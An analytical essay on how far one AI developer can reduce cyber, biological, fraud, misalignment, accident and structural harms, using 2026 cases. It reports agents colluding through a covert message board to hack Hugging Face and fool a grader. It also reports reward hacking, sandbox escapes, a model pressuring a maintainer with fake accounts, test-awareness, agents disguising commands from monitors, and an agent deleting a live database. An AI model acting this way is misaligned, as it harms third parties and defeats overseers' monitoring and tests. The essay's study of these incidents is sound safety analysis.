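Defenders can repair software, so cyberattacks are a good test of whether a head start helps. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic limited access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities. Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, although the two models may not be equally capable.

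Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In open-source software, where the maintainers who make repairs are often volunteers, fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public ledger of flaws on two dates. On 8 September, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. By 2 November it listed 217, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had yet to be sent.

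Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported, across 680 projects. KIberblick's German analysis *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed". Depending on the definition, maintainers have repaired 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them. Both figures leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products.

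Some of those partners seem to have used the time well. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. A volunteer who suddenly receives dozens of reports doesn't have staff to assign to them, as large companies do.

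VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is too harsh in comparing the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines findings as every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those, including known flaws and ones that maintainers are unlikely to repair.

The complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic admits in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that a shortage of people to check findings is holding it back. It has sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By November he had assessed 25 of the 34 published ones, of which 19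 described no security flaw and the other six were minor.

AI may not be ready to take over the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious flaws under varying instructions. Few of the patches were complete repairs. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend close supervision by engineers who know the software, but such engineers are scarce.

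A patch protects users only once they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the interval between the day Mozilla publishes a fix for its Firefox browser and the day users receive it. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks for about $1,000 of computing. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger for a short time. The AI developer has no control over that interval, so the software's maker has to shorten it.

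There is less evidence of what attackers have done with these abilities. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly listed flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. This suggests that attackers will use freely available tools, but it doesn't prove that they switch models, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

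A single developer can only delay AI-enabled cyberattacks, by roughly four to seven months on current evidence. The delay helps organisations that can find software flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes within that time. Most open-source projects can't yet do this, so a developer that wants the delay to be useful could pay for some of the repair work as well as the search for flaws.

### Biological and chemical weapons

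Anthropic's policy distinguishes the danger that a model could help people with a basic technical education make known weapons from the danger that it could substitute for the few specialists able to design new ones. Safeguards probably work better against people with only basic training, who depend more on the model's help and are less skilled at getting past its filters. The second danger calls for stronger protection because a well-funded team can keep trying and may attempt to steal the weights.

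The lag on cyber tasks is a poor guide to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about biology from its cyber tests. If biological ability spreads about as fast as general ability, the best closed model will be the only one with a given ability for three or four months. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a project might last longer than that and be finished with another model's help.

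Defenders have more trouble using a few months here than in software, because they can't send out a vaccine the way they would a browser update. They can improve disease surveillance and the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material, but much of that work belongs to governments and laboratory suppliers. Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. That is a sensible use of the delay if policymakers act on the recommendations.

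Even a small percentage of this risk can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people. Safeguards that block 95% of that risk for four months would prevent about 300 expected deaths, which would easily justify a 24% increase in computing costs. The benefit disappears if the attackers wait out those four months, and nobody knows how many would.

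While only one developer has a model with the dangerous ability, it can remove most of the misuse risk, provided its safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights. Over two years or more, it can only delay the risk. The developer of the first open-weight model to reach the same level then has the most influence, because it can't take back the weights once it publishes them.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

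A fraudster doesn't need the best model to write a persuasive email in good Spanish. Older open-weight models can write one, as can many people. The lag gives almost no protection here, because the necessary ability has been freely available for years. OpenAI's 2025 report supports this, at least for the groups the company caught, which mostly used AI to carry out familiar methods faster.

Bans and filters still have some use. They make a large operation switch tools, and the developer may learn something from the attacker's account that a social network or bank could not see. But social networks and banks are better placed to stop the harm, because a social network can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote their posts, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment.

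AI can help defenders stop attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank in the Glasswing programme stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case from the company that sells the model, but the help would have been just as useful if the criminal had used a rival's model or none.

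One developer's restrictions do little to reduce the total amount of ordinary fraud and propaganda. The exception would be an ability that no freely available model has, such as faking a live video call well enough to fool a relative. The first developer to build it could delay the harm by limiting access, and could use the time to warn banks.

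## Misalignment: what a developer controls in its own models

A developer has more direct control over misalignment in its own models than over misuse or structural harm. The danger in misalignment comes from the model itself, and the company that trained the model can retrain it, test it, monitor what it does and refuse to run it without asking a rival or a government. With misuse, a criminal blocked by one company's filters can try another company's model. OpenAI had this control over its models in the summer of 2026 and still let its agents break into another company.

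### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full ability. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

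METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

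The agents could already produce the flags, because they had worked out within hours how the test generated them. But they believed an automated marker would read their transcripts to see how they had got the answer, and they wanted to find out how it worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a marker. METR thinks fooling it was the main motive for the attack, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions.

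Either way, this was misalignment rather than an accident, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's reason for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. The agents ran code inside its systems, took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data belonging to some of its users. OpenAI's customers lost nothing, though OpenAI itself faced consequences, including a long investigation and the loss of a research model. This is an externality of the kind described earlier, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but had to deal with the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably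 responsible.

By its own account, OpenAI had several chances to stop it. In May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some of the routes and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found a new way out the next day. OpenAI could also have removed the broken tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

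OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards would probably also have helped. In preliminary experiments, the models were in some cases more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

METR did not check these claims. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it calls those agents often unreliable, and did not investigate OpenAI's response to the incident. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its missed chances, but it had reason to present its commercial products as safer than its prototypes. Even allowing for that motive, OpenAI could very likely have prevented the attack alone.

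### Training

The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. The training also unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by trying inputs on a hidden original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied it. The reward it earned made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the model, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computers had also become more common in one of those runs.

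A developer can change what it rewards, but it has to decide which shortcuts are bad. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut. A developer that penalises every workaround may end up with a model that gives up too easily.

Anthropic's recent results suggest how much a developer can improve its own models. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of test scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%, so the low rate isn't unique to Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs,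 2026) also reports the improvement.

That is a 92% reduction, which Anthropic made without needing a rival's consent. If the change carries over to ordinary use, one developer can make fast progress on its own models.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Whether it does carry over is hard to tell, as Mythos 5 showed. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than every other earlier Claude model. It also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were wrong.

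A month later AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's tests had found the tendency, but the model still reached a setting where it could act on it.

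Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

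Newer models notice tests more often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own investigators, using tools that read a model's internal activity, found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that no real person will get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

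A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty could matter. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and *u* its rate in the rest. The rate that testers measure is

*at* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If AISI's 96% also applied to the sandbox tests, a measured rate of 3.1% would fit any value of *u* from zero to about 78%. At 78%, the model would never misbehave when it suspected a test but usually would when it didn't. The 3.1% figure can't rule out this extreme case, though the two figures come from different tests, and a model that considers a possibility may not act on it. The 3.1% figure is good evidence that Anthropic can change how a model behaves in tests, but weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it doesn't suspect one.

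According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. OpenAI says its own newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

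### Monitoring models at work

Monitoring covers real tasks, so it can catch behaviour a test misses. Typically, a second AI model reads an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes as it plans, and blocks anything dangerous or passes it to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Monitors may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. One problem is invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5, since a monitor that accepts them will let the action through. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a developer's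 records could look better each year even as they become weaker evidence that its models are safe.

Searching old transcripts is also useful, and usually only the developer has all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models entering outside systems. An evaluation partner had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case from January. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but these searches only find break-ins after they happen, in the January case seven months later. Claude also did much of the reading, and may have missed things for the same reasons that the models under review went wrong.

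Agents may interfere with the records as well. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

### Keeping a model back

OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack, and only a few of its staff used it. Withholding a model from customers therefore protects outsiders only if the company also limits what the model can access from inside the company. After the incident, OpenAI restricted access to the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

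Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats some catastrophes as more likely to arise from the company's own use of its models than from its customers' use. Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally, which seems the right time, since a review before public release would come too late for a case like OpenAI's.

A better-behaved model isn't always safer to run. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 safety document for Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model both its best-aligned so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does twenty times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

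Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside review of the newer models' safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating.

### Other companies' models

Hugging Face would still have been exposed to OpenAI's agents however well Anthropic had trained Claude. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If one of them cuts its risk by 92%, as much as Anthropic cut sandbox violations, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 7.9%. If all five do so, it falls to 0.8%. Nobody knows whether the risk of disaster falls in proportion to sandbox violations, but most of the possible reduction depends on the other four developers.

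Those other companies do have the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

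A developer can help its rivals by publishing what it learns. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report on the attack, which OpenAI released partly so that other companies could improve their containment and monitoring. Advice on sealing off a test environment is fairly easy to copy, but training methods are harder to share because they are also commercial secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning.

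Publishing a safety method doesn't make a rival's models safer unless the rival adopts it. The rival may choose not to, because monitoring uses computing time and a model that has learned not to look for workarounds may finish fewer hard tasks than a competitor's. A developer can't retrain another developer's models, but it can make adoption more likely by releasing working code and tests along with its results.

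### Can careful building make these models safe?

Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on today's models, before they reach critical levels of capability, could "greatly reduce the risk". Earlier models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers, but today's models do go wrong in these ways. Amodei doesn't think one careful company is enough, though. Anthropic has committed to admitting embedded evaluators, but his plan to slow development depends on other companies and on governments.

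Amodei also warns that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR team's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

The opposing view is that no developer yet knows how to make such models safe, so one company being careful changes little. AISI says that alignment is not solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose position Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until it is solved.

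Großmann doubts that anyone can solve misalignment in general. For sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system will always obey a given rule, and no finite set of tests can certify its behaviour across an unlimited range of situations. Rare failures also add up. An agent that goes badly wrong once in a million tasks will do so about ten times a day if it does ten million tasks daily.

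These mathematical limits weaken Amodei's case less than they seem to. They rule out a general guarantee, but a developer could still reduce the risk a great deal. Großmann accepts that the limits concern the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. Similar limits apply to ordinary programs, and engineers still write reliable software by keeping it simple enough to check. The Hugging Face attack is also evidence against the claim that one company's care changes little, because OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack with measures it already had.

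Amodei's optimism is weakest for the most dangerous models, because the evidence for progress comes from models whose failures people could still discover and contain. A failure rate of 3.1% in tests may be tolerable when the result is a stolen password, but it would be far too high for a model that could do irreversible damage. The two sides disagree most about whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones, and neither side can test that yet.

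### Groups of agents

Großmann also argues that agents can cause harm together even when each one is aligned. For example, a thousand agents might each be told to book scarce hospital supplies for their own employer. Every agent would be doing what its employer wants, but their combined orders could empty the warehouses and leave other hospitals with nothing. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

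The Hugging Face attack supports this argument only in part. The agents were not well aligned individually, since they knew the attack was out of scope. But being in a group made them more dangerous. Some joined because others had, some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest, and together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. OpenAI concluded that messages from other agents had helped divert the models from their tasks.

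A developer can test its own agents in large groups and train them to refuse when other agents propose something out of bounds. It can't do this alone for the mixed groups that will form as agents from different companies trade and negotiate. Each company would need access to the others' models, or at least a shared place to test them.

### How much one developer can do

At 2026 capability levels, a developer can probably prevent most of the serious harm that its own misaligned models would cause. This removes only its own share of the total risk from all developers, though that share could be most of the total if the developer is far enough ahead. Effort spent this way still reduces total risk more than the same effort spent on safeguards against misuse, because an attacker blocked by those safeguards can turn to a rival's model. For models much more capable than today's, no developer has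 shown that its training, tests and monitoring would be enough. A developer could rely only on not building or running such a model, which wouldn't stop a rival from doing so.

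## Accidents: errors by developers and by those who deploy their models

Who can fix an error depends on where it starts. The attack on Hugging Face began with the developer, when OpenAI unintentionally set its agents some impossible exercises. Other accidents start in the products that companies build on a model, or in the organisations that use those products.

### The model, the product and the organisation

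A model can make mistakes. Shah and colleagues mention AI systems that took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. Only the developer can retrain the model. The developer can also test it on many kinds of task and release it in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm.

A product can fail even when the model behind it is good. The product's maker decides which tools an agent can use, which actions need a person's approval and what the user sees. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) linked 83% of workplace incidents to systems that behaved differently from how workers wanted. Often the workers had wanted precision and got something basic. In 74% of the mismatched tasks, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers' preferences, which tended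 to favour speed and efficiency. These figures are rough because a language model judged the causes from news reports and the developers surveyed had not necessarily built the systems involved.

The organisation that uses an agent decides how much access the agent gets, who checks its work and whether there are backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a company that gave an agent access to its production server and lost a finished season.

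An organisation can cause an accident even when its AI works correctly. During one week in November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, airlines and government agencies. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed some of them on badly applied patches for flaws that AI had found. Security staff had more patches than they could test. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the work. But this explanation may not cover many of the outages. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, examined nine from that week and found explicit reports of patching work in only one, at the National Security Agency. Organisations can reduce this kind of error by trying each patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it.

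### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a password problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, and the whole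 thing took nine seconds. The next morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who came to collect cars.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If so, the loss of the live data was an accident, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent's instructions also included a rule against running irreversible commands unless asked, at least in version-control software, so deleting anything without permission was arguably a small case of misalignment too.

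Four companies could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse:

- Anthropic could have trained the model to ask before deleting data, though training makes such mistakes rarer without ruling them out.
- Cursor could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane points out that its documentation advertises protection against destructive commands.
- PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. The latest one it could restore by itself was three months old.
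- Railway could have delayed the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but programs that used its API (the channel through which software sends commands) got no such period.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company later recovered the data. Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers. Narrower tokens existed, but the company admits that its process for creating tokens left the choice unclear and that the easiest route gave more access than necessary.

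Railway probably had the best chance to act, because it had already been warned. Eleven days earlier, another customer had reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour period applied only to the website. The customer described the mistake as their own and didn't mention an agent. An undo period protects against mistakes by both people and agents, and Railway could add one without anyone else's agreement. It had done so by 1 May, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

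The harm at PocketOS required several protections to fail together, so the probabilities multiply. Let *m* be the chance that the model attempts a damaging action during a task, *c* the chance that the product lets it through, and *r* the chance that nobody can reverse it. The chance of lasting damage is

*m* × *c* × *r*.

Any party that halves its own factor halves the risk, whatever the other two factors are. This makes accidents much easier to reduce alone than the disaster in the example of five developers, where one company could eliminate its own risk and still leave four-fifths of the total. The calculation assumes that the other factors stay the same. If a company stops checking the agent's work because the model has improved, *c* rises as *m* falls.

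### Can ordinary safety engineering cope with agents?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that testing and other standard safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because the paper defines "severe" as significant harm to humanity. Defences against attackers should also stop people who make mistakes. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable models should make fewer of them.

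For extra assurance, they recommend staged deployment, as with self-driving cars, and "shields", which check that each action is safe before a machine carries it out. A system that cooled data centres used a shield to stay within safe operating limits. They also recommend keeping AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons.

They allow two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and military rivals might deploy unreliable systems because they fear falling behind. One careful company could do little about those military deployments, because competition drives them.

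The PocketOS incident fits the argument about attackers. A thief with the same token could have deleted the same volume, so a good defence against thieves would also have stopped the agent, but Railway and PocketOS didn't have one in place. DeepMind's conclusion depends on people continuing to apply good safety practices to AI, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

Some of those practices are less useful when an agent acts quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone watching to save many of them. Human checks still work if the agent has to wait for approval, and permission limits and undo periods work at any speed. Agents may also make their mistakes worse. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on.

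Better models may not fully solve the problem either. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. One case doesn't show how often the newer model errs, and its rate may well be lower. But companies give better models more to do. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per task and handles ten times as many tasks without supervision, the number of accidents rises fivefold.

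Even so, none of these incidents came close to severe harm as DeepMind defines it, and its ranking of the dangers still looks right. The ranking would be less certain for agents that control power grids or large payments, because their actions may be impossible to undo.

### How product teams rank risks

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far companies apply these practices. It draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers who worked on products that use agents rather than on training frontier models. Before the interview, each developer chose the risks relevant to their product. During the hour-long interview, they ranked five of these, picked at random, and explained the order. They also took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

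The participants paid most attention to risks close to the product and judged priority largely by business success. When explaining their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures in live use, and 11 compliance with regulations. They paid less attention to wider effects, such as job losses and end users' privacy. Some ranked risks higher because nobody understood how to fix them, and ranked others lower because the fix looked simple.

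They had trouble acting on their priorities. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering work, and 12 said that safeguards made the agent less useful. Fifteen described risks as partly another team's responsibility or outside their own job. Seventeen worried that the controls were unreliable, often because another AI model ran them.

All the participants worked for one company and already had experience of reducing risks, so the average product team may well be less careful. They were also describing their own work. Still, the focus on business success gives teams a fairly good reason to prevent accidents such as an agent deleting a client's data, which would hurt the business. That reason is weaker when an accident harms people who never buy the product.

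### Why incentives work here, and where they fail

Customers notice accidents. A rental company that loses its bookings complains to PocketOS, which complains to Railway, and each can cancel its contract. Crane also consulted lawyers, and a company that made a faulty product can be held liable. By contrast, the victims of a cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer whose model the attacker used.

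These incentives are much weaker when many users of one model fail at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI to manage drug orders, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in a given week. If the errors are independent, about ten hospitals have one each week and their neighbours can help. If all the errors come from a single flaw in a shared model, all 1,000 hospitals fail together in about one week out of 100, and none fail in the other weeks. The average number of failures is the same, but in the bad week nobody has spare drugs or staff to lend. Each hospital's risk is 1% in both cases, so none has a reason to pay more for a different model. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a 2026 paper on shared models, cites a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each user but can leave society worse off.

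Users of the same product already lose service together when it fails. OpenAI's customers could not start new tasks with its Workspace Agents for nearly ten hours in November 2026, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026). A shared error of judgement is less obvious than an outage and could go unnoticed for months.

Buying models from different developers gives limited protection against errors, because the models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the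 forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some of this agreement may reflect the questions more than the models, since hard questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but a hospital that uses one model to back up another still has no working backup if both fail on the same hard case.

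A developer can reduce the danger from a faulty update by sending each update to a small share of customers first. It can't do much about a flaw that its rivals' models share, except tell those rivals about it.

Incentives also fail when nobody reports an accident. The loss on 13 April stayed in a support thread, and Railway changed its API only after Crane's case became public. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases, mostly with news reports as evidence, so it will miss an accident if the company quietly restores a backup. The frontier developer may not hear about the accident either, and then it can't correct the model. Governments would have to decide whether to require companies to report accidents.

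A frontier developer can remove only its own share of the accident risk, by building models that make fewer mistakes and releasing them carefully. Most ordinary accidents still don't require collective action, because the product's maker, the hosting company or the organisation using the agent can often prevent lasting damage alone and usually has a commercial reason to do so. The main exception is failures shared across many users, which one developer can prevent only when the flaw is confined to its own model.

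## Structural harms: jobs, power and shared information

Each company harmed by the PocketOS deletion had a supplier to complain to, but a graduate who gets no interviews because employers now give junior work to an AI has nobody comparable. The employers broke no law, the AI did what they wanted, and its developer sold a product that works. There can also be nobody comparable to complain to when power becomes concentrated or when people lose the ability to agree on basic facts.

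### Work and labour's share of income

People start to lose work when an AI can do a task for less than it costs to pay someone. When one employer hires fewer people for that task, its competitors have to do the same or charge more than it does, so the change spreads even among employers who would rather keep their staff. Workers then find it harder to ask for a raise, because their employer can use the AI instead. The money that used to pay wages goes into lower prices, the employer's profits and the AI company's revenue.

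This chain can break at several points. An AI that helps a clerk do more work may make the clerk more worth hiring. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) raises the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers will benefit most.

Economists track part of the problem through the labour share, the fraction of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits. This share can fall even when total pay rises. If a country's income grows from 100 to 130 and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 65, while all other income rises from 40 to 65.

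Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half, and corporate profits took a record share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which is also at a record low.

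AI can explain little of labour's low share of income, because most of the fall came too early. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. But the share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of the 12.5 percentage points had probably been lost before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

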